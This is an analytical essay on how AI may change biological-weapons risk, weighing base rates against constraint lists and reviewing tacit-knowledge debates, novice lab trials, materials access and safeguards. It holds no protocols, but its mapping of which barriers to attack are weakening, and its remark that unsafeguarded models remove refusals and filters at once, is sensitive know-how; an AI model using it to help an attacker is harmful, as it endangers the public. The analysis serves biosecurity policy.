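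But at least one of his comparisons contains a slip. The main text converts the 32 assassination plots into a rate of about 0.1 per million people a year. The appendix uses the same plots to get one in 400 million, which is 40 times lower. The lower rate is consistent with an adult population of about 175 million over roughly 80 years. Righetti settled on his final figures by judgement, so it's unclear how much the slip affected them. If the rates for science graduates and others were ten times lower, the rounded inputs would imply that AI raises the risk from 0.12% to 0.33%, not quite tripling it.

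Reviewers did not lower the figure that far. In March and April 2025, six subject experts and five superforecasters read a draft and gave their own estimates. Their median forecast rose from 0.1% a year (range 0.01–1%) to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) with AI. The six experts alone went from 0.2% to 0.6%, a smaller rise than Righetti's, mainly because they expected AI to make far fewer people capable, 350,000 against his 981,000. The superforecasters gave somewhat higher rates than he did for how many people would try.

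The reviewers' broad agreement only modestly supports the model. They had seen Righetti's numbers and reasoning before giving their own, which tends to pull estimates together, and an error in the draft could have influenced all of them. Some individuals' ranges also did not overlap.

Trial results can at least test the scenario's starting assumption that AI raises success by ten percentage points. In the Boston trial, the confidence interval for the difference had an upper limit of 6.9 points, so the mid-2025 models appear to have fallen short. The comparison is imperfect because Righetti's threshold involves three months of work on one continuous project, while the Boston participants spent eight weeks on separate tasks. They were also paid to attend, whereas his success rates allow for people who give up. A trial of newer models could produce a different result, and the risk model would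 then give a rough estimate of how much the yearly risk should change.

Righetti suggests treating his results as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI, since they cover only one of many scenarios. The published ranges reflect his uncertainty about the six inputs but don't account for other kinds of attack.

### What a base rate contains

A base rate reflects every constraint that held in the past, including those nobody has noticed, which gives it a great advantage over any list of constraints. The insurer's 2% reflects good locks and alert guards, but also the difficulty of selling a famous painting, even if the insurer has never thought about that. If employees committed some of the 40 thefts, the rate includes those too, even if nobody would have listed employees as a possible route.

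The same feature makes a base rate misleading once one of those constraints changes. If someone starts selling a device that opens every museum's locks, the rate calculated from ten years of records will still be 2%, and the insurer may have to wait years for enough new thefts to correct it. Someone with a list of constraints would see at once that one no longer held, and could estimate how many thieves the locks had been stopping. But the estimate would be too high if they had forgotten how hard it is to find a buyer, and too low if they had forgotten about employees.

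The two methods can also disagree about the direction of a change. In the tournament, forecasters went well below the historical rate because medicine had improved since most of the great epidemics. Someone considering engineered pathogens might forecast a higher rate than the historical one because a barrier is weakening. Both adjustments require some idea of which conditions produced the record, so a forecaster who departs from a base rate is already reasoning about constraints, even if only informally.

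Some modellers therefore estimate the level of risk from history, then use a list of constraints that AI might weaken to estimate how the risk would change. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, for example, start from a baseline without AI. The baseline already reflects the effects of unknown constraints, so nobody has to name them. This works only if AI doesn't affect those unknown constraints and the modellers know how much each weakened constraint mattered before. Removing a museum's locks would double thefts if the locks had stopped half of the thieves who would otherwise have succeeded, but it would change nothing if the thieves who failed had all given up for other reasons.

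Righetti's model accounts for the unknown constraints largely through its estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. He bases that estimate partly on past plots, which were rare for reasons that nobody can fully separate. Forecasters in the tournament thought that biological weapons had little appeal because they are hard to aim and other weapons are easier to get. Some potential attackers may also have had moral limits, and others may have assumed that they would fail. AI could remove the expectation of failure, but it would not change the weapons' limited appeal or the attackers' moral limits. An analyst who kept the historical rate would then be counting a constraint that no longer existed. Righetti allowed for this by doubling the rate for everyone without a biology PhD, but the record of past attacks does not show whether that was too much or too little.

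## Which constraints weaken as AI improves

A constraint erodes when it weakens as AI or other technology improves. A constraint can also turn out to be weaker than people thought without having eroded, and what an analyst should do next depends on which is the case.

Suppose burglars rarely get into a museum, and the guards think this is because few people can pick its locks. AI might teach burglars to pick them, or it might make the skill unnecessary, for example by controlling a cheap robot that picks the locks. Or the locks may never have been the binding constraint, because most burglars could already pick them and only the alarm kept them out.

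A trial that gives some people AI lessons in lock-picking will detect the change if AI is supplying the skill. If AI has made the skill unnecessary, the trial may find nothing even as thefts rise. If the alarm was always the binding constraint, the lessons won't lead to many more thefts, but any cap on thefts that the guards based on how few people can pick locks was already wrong before AI arrived.

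Tacit knowledge is the most disputed example. Many specialists think it is the main thing stopping untrained people from making biological weapons, while others think it was never as large an obstacle as it seemed.

### The case that tacit knowledge limits weapons

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who works on biodefence at George Mason University, takes its best historical examples from two Soviet weapons that a Russian institute designed and sent to other facilities for production. The facilities received samples and extensive written procedures, but neither could make its weapon until people from the original team came to help. Production at one of them, in Kazakhstan, took five years in all. Even after the visitors had filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, adapting the procedure to local equipment, conditions and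 expertise took three years of experiments.

These were professionals with government money, so a beginner with a chatbot should find the work harder still. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI can't close the gap by giving clearer instructions, because instructions contain only the knowledge that someone has managed to put into words. Some skills are unconscious, and people pass them on without noticing as they work side by side. Other knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. She adds that beginners can't tell when an AI model's advice is wrong.

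Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI reached a similar view after interviewing biologists. In *Tacit Knowledge*, she compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone more experienced and then failing repeatedly. Her main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult attempted a biological attack from a rooftop but harmed nobody because it had made mistakes at several steps.

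The cult attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, all of which failed, according to a reconstruction cited by Sørensen (2026) in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*. Sørensen also describes how Islamic State spent more than $10 million a year on chemical and biological weapons and had hundreds of people working on them, but never had a usable biological weapon. Bergen (2026) suggests in the journal *CTC Sentinel* that US officials who feared a biological attack by al-Qaeda after 2001 might have worried less if they had known more of this history.

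Money and information were not enough for these groups, but it is less clear that tacit knowledge was what they lacked. According to Sørensen, Aum repeatedly stopped work and destroyed equipment because it feared the police were coming, so its failures are also evidence that police pressure works. A reader who had worked with DNA told Olvera that her essay slightly exaggerated the difficulty of routine laboratory work and that the cult had been freakishly incompetent. If the reader is right, a more capable group could have succeeded with the same information.

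*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises a RAND paper in which Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reject the argument altogether and say that people should stop presuming tacit knowledge is a barrier. They divide tacit knowledge into smaller abilities and argue that an AI model could give useful written guidance on many of them. Their main example is a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself to build a bomb from information on the internet. He had to solve unexpected problems, so he did more than follow a recipe. But he worked with chemicals, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends partly on living material being sensitive to small changes in its surroundings.

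### Skills that take days and judgement that takes years

In October 2026 researchers at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, published a more detailed objection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, complain that people use one term for everything from measuring liquids to the intuition of a veteran scientist. They separate the skills by how long each takes to learn:

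| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they think the simplest route to a biological attack needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the small number of people with expert judgement doesn't cap the number who could carry out an attack.

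Scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them estimated the times in the table, and their estimates fit the available evidence fairly well. In the Boston trial, about four in five beginners learned to measure small volumes and more than half grew cells within eight weeks. The three years of adaptation in Kazakhstan fit the slower end of the table. The two sides therefore disagree more about which skills an attacker would need than about how long skills take to learn. SecureBio has good reasons not to publish a step-by-step answer, but without one, outsiders can't check its claim about the simplest route.

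Jia and colleagues also point out that many people already have basic laboratory skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. Most of these people had teachers or teammates, so the numbers are weak evidence of what a beginner could learn alone. But a limit that applies only to beginners would not constrain this large group.

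### Where the beginners went wrong

In the Boston trial, beginners with AI completed the core tasks no more often than beginners without it, which seemed to support those who emphasise hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested that interpretation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* in November 2026. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, compared participants' AI conversations with their laboratory notebooks.

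They looked closely at one task, which began with choosing materials and a method, a step participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly because their requests included the right items. But many had also requested other items, and the notebooks showed that some then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 33 people used the right materials, and 29 of those also used a method that could have worked.

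| People in the AI group | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable approach | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the choice | 93% | 48% |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 21% | 41% |

The total number of successes is the same in both columns, but the reanalysis implies that better advice could have helped many more people. In the original count, perfect advice on the choice could have helped only four people, adding about one success at a 21% success rate. In the new count, it could have helped 31. If those 31 had then done the manual work as well as the other 29, there would have been about 13 more successes, for a total of 25. An analyst who thought manual skill was the binding constraint would have expected almost nothing from better advice, even though it might have doubled the number of successes.

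The 41% is probably too high for everyone who requested materials, because the 29 were not a random subset. People who found a workable approach may have been more careful or more talented in the laboratory. If none of the other 31 would have succeeded with the right approach, the hands-on success rate for all 60 would be 20%. The SecureBio and RAND team acknowledge that nobody can tell how those 31 would have done. The counts also cover only one task in one group. Hands-on skill remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 still failed.

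The team found that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they cope better with badly written questions. This weakens Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that beginners can't spot bad advice. If the advice is usually right, beginners need less of an expert's judgement, even though they may still be unable to spot bad advice when they get it. It would take another trial to find out how much difference this makes in a laboratory.

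Whether knowledge is written or tacit also doesn't reliably predict how useful AI is. The trial's clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, and Active Site interpreted the results to mean that AI may have helped modestly with tasks involving tacit knowledge.

### Written knowledge, materials and time

**Written knowledge** has weakened the most as a constraint. In the computer-based trial *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI far outperformed those with only the internet, even though the models had safeguards. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, explains in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that someone with AI can ask one question and get a synthesised answer, while someone with a search engine has to find the pieces and will probably fail. But Olvera notes that most of the relevant knowledge has been public for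 decades, so a lack of it can't have been what stopped trained biologists, and easier access makes little difference to them.

Specialised software for biological design used to require expertise of its own. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether seven leading AI models could choose and operate such software for a user. Many models scored around 80% when asked which program suited a given function, but all did worse when the question came as part of a realistic project. They could run the programs, though most did so inconsistently, and giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. Many failures came from mishandling data or working without supervision. These are general weaknesses of AI agents, which have been improving quickly, so this constraint seems likely to keep weakening.

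Longer tasks are still harder for AI models than answering questions. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported in October 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found models were improving on biology questions but struggling to complete a design task from start to finish.

**Materials and equipment** are different because nobody can download them. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that "physical bottlenecks still matter, but they are weakening." It counts laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental testing among the remaining barriers. That conclusion seems right, but the reasons the report gives for the weakening are mostly gaps in safeguards, such as rules that don't cover every company. Those gaps matter, but many would exist without AI,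 and governments could close them. The report doesn't measure how quickly physical access is becoming easier.

In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed two experts who tried to estimate how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and thought that adding the private sector could multiply this by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He assumed that 10% had the specialised knowledge, that one laboratory in ten had the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred had long enough unsupervised access. That left 40 to 70 people, less than a hundredth of Sharkey's total. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice.

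Montague's calculation treats each limit separately, so it can be used to estimate what happens when AI weakens one of them. If AI gave everyone the specialised knowledge, his total would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700 people, but no further unless equipment and access changed too. However, he multiplied the three shares as if they were independent. If the people with the knowledge all work in the laboratories with the equipment, the total is already 400 to 700, and spreading the knowledge to people without equipment would add nobody.

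**Time for experiment** limits even people who have everything else they need. Cells take time to grow, and a design that looks good on a screen may not work. The Belfer Center notes that in medicine, an AI model's prediction that a drug will work remains uncertain until laboratory and clinical tests confirm it. It also reports that the number of new drugs approved per $1 billion of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2012, a roughly hundredfold fall. Research tools improved enormously over those decades, so faster early steps don't guarantee a faster process overall. The comparison is imperfect because drug companies, unlike attackers, have to show that their products are safe.

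AI can also shorten the work by making some experiments unnecessary. Software that predicts which designs will fail lets researchers skip testing them, which is one reason drug companies want it. The remaining experiments take as long as before, so the time saved depends on how many experiments a project can drop. In the Boston trial, AI seems to have saved people growing cells a few days, but that was on one short task, and it would be risky to assume the same proportional saving for a project that takes months.

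### Skilled people and organisations

Much of the disagreement about tacit knowledge disappears when analysts specify which attacker they mean. In June 2026, Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness published its first national assessment of man-made biological threats since 2020. According to Sørensen, the assessment found that AI gives people without a professional background only a limited advantage but gives competent people a significant one, especially in developing new weapons.

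The finding about untrained people needs updating more than the other. The centre cited a student exercise from 2023 and RAND's study from 2024, which both used models that are now very old. It also argued that chatbots make things up, so someone who already knows the subject has to check their answers. That was a good reason for caution about the 2025 models, but it weakens as errors become rarer.

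Sørensen suggests that the binding constraint depends on what an attacker already has. Aum Shinrikyo lacked practical skill and good organisation, so extra information would not have helped it much. A group with a working laboratory and trained staff has already overcome those obstacles, and may instead be limited by the number of designs it can consider, which AI can help increase. This is Sørensen's own argument, but it explains how the Danish centre could find a small effect for one group and a large effect for another.

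**Organisation** is a constraint because no single person has all the necessary skills. Staff in the US weapons programme, which ended in 1969, included microbiologists, vets, engineers, chemists and statisticians. Each stage of development needs different expertise, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts concentrate too much on the early stage, where AI is most obviously useful. She also notes that secret programmes usually organise themselves to avoid detection, which makes learning harder.

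A sufficiently capable AI system might replace some members of a team, leaving fewer people to recruit and fewer who could inform the police. According to Sørensen, the Danish centre thought current models were not close to replacing a research team. AI could take over the writing and planning sooner, but it would not necessarily reproduce what a laboratory team learns by working together. Automated laboratories might do so, and Olvera reports that even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. But today's automated laboratories are built for particular jobs, and experts have to recalibrate them for each new job.

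### Intent and accidents

The Danish assessment concludes that the risk depends increasingly on intention and less on limits of technology or access. The centre estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in virology that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. Few, if any, need a chatbot to teach them laboratory skills, so something other than a lack of those skills must explain why such people rarely carry out attacks.

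Like forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Olvera thinks biological weapons have little appeal for most purposes. She adds that attackers can't choose when a disease spreads, and can't easily protect their own side without revealing their plans. She counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the letters sent in the United States in 2001. AI also makes it easier to use alternatives such as bombs and cyberattacks, so she thinks it hasn't yet given attackers much reason to switch to biological weapons.

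This argument is a good one for people who want to achieve something specific. It applies less to anyone who wants to cause as many deaths as possible, since they might not see an uncontrollable weapon as a drawback. Olvera accepts that new kinds of attackers could appear, for instance among people whose lives are badly disrupted by economic change. Sørensen worries that trained biologists who lose their careers to automation will also lose a strong reason not to break the law. She calls this conjecture, and there is no evidence yet that it is happening.

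Some evidence suggests that people are trying to misuse AI for this purpose. According to an article in the Danish newspaper *Børsen*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that over eight months it had identified and stopped several operations in which people used Claude for dangerous biological research (Østergaard, 2026, *Anthropic hævder at have stoppet aktører i at udvikle biovåben*). Outsiders can't easily check the company's account. The cases also don't show whether AI increased the number of people with such intentions, because nobody knows how many there were before or how many used other tools.

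A cap on risk based on the scarcity of malicious people would leave out accidents, which require no intent to harm. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) warns that accidental releases are already a serious weakness as AI expands what biological researchers can do. If AI leads to more research with dangerous material, the number of accidents could rise.

### Ceilings on harm

Some physical limits on severity, such as the size and dispersal of the human population, don't weaken as AI improves. But many ceilings that analysts use for biological harm come from experience with known diseases, which is a weaker basis than a physical limit. According to Sørensen, for example, Soviet scientists found that making a strain more lethal often made it less able to spread, but this tendency may have exceptions.

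The Danish centre thinks AI could theoretically predict proteins more potent than any now known. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) cites recent work in which scientists used AI to help produce new viruses. These findings make it unsafe to treat the worst known case as a maximum, though neither shows that anyone can make something worse than nature has.

### Constraints that weaken together

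Several of these constraints depend on how capable AI models are. A more capable model may explain published work better, correct more of a beginner's mistakes and plan a project more competently. Two of the three technical barriers in GovAI's model concern knowledge or skill, so the same improvement could lower both. Automated laboratories could reduce the need for practical skill, a team and time. The materials constraint is less closely tied to the others, so limits on materials are more useful for bounding a scenario.

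An analyst who tests constraints one at a time can underestimate the effect of a cause that weakens several at once. Suppose a threat route requires three independent conditions, each with a 10% chance of holding, so the chance that all three hold is 0.1%. A new AI model doubles each chance to 20%. Changing any one condition alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so the analyst might add three such increases to the original 0.1% and predict a total of 0.4%. But the model changes all three conditions together, so the new total is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%.

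The error grows as the improvements get larger. If the model raised each chance from 10% to 50%, the one-at-a-time method would predict 1.3%, while the true figure would be 12.5%. Olvera thinks policymakers will find it harder to track how partial capabilities interact than to track any one of them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, on the other side of the debate, makes the compatible recommendation to judge each new technology by its effect on the whole process and not on a single stage.

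Nobody can say with much confidence how quickly this will happen. *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, from the German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB), concludes that future changes cannot be assessed reliably and recommends continuous monitoring instead. A bound on this kind of risk should therefore be dated and list findings that would make it obsolete, such as a trial in which beginners with newer models do much better.

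### Strengthening safeguards

Safeguards can become stronger while other constraints weaken. In the example with three conditions at 20%, a safeguard that cut one of them to 2.5% would bring the overall figure back to 0.1%. The cut would have to be eightfold because it would be offsetting the weakening of all three conditions.

AI companies can restrict their own models. In RAND's tests of biological software, leading models with private weights frequently refused to help with risky tasks or were blocked by outside filters. These protections can offset the weakening of several constraints at once, since the same model would otherwise supply the knowledge, the planning and the corrections. They are also a shared point of failure, because someone using an equally capable model without them would get all of this help at once.

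Governments can restrict access to physical materials and equipment whatever happens to AI models. The Belfer Center wants the United States to screen all orders for synthetic DNA, verify customers and license sensitive laboratory equipment. TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026) discusses similar checks on DNA orders, along with access controls for the most powerful biological AI models. These proposals would mostly affect legitimate researchers, who make up nearly all the customers, and the burden on them would depend largely on how quickly they can get approval.

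Older measures such as export controls and inspections may work partly by making tacit knowledge matter more. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls force a secret programme to collect equipment from many sources, some of it incompatible or poorly suited. The programme then has to run more experiments, which expose gaps in its skills. Inspections can disrupt it even if they find nothing, because programmes have stopped work, moved equipment or destroyed material when they feared discovery. She favours strengthening these measures before regulating new technology. That priority is reasonable if hands-on skill remains the binding constraint, but riskier if AI or automated laboratories make that skill less important.

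Other safeguards limit how much harm follows an attack or accident. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and medical countermeasures. According to the World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026), AI is already reducing the time for genetic sequencing and surveillance of pathogens from weeks to hours. Earlier detection would also help against natural outbreaks, and it doesn't require predicting an attacker's route. But faster analysis reduces harm only if someone has collected a sample and health services can act on the result.
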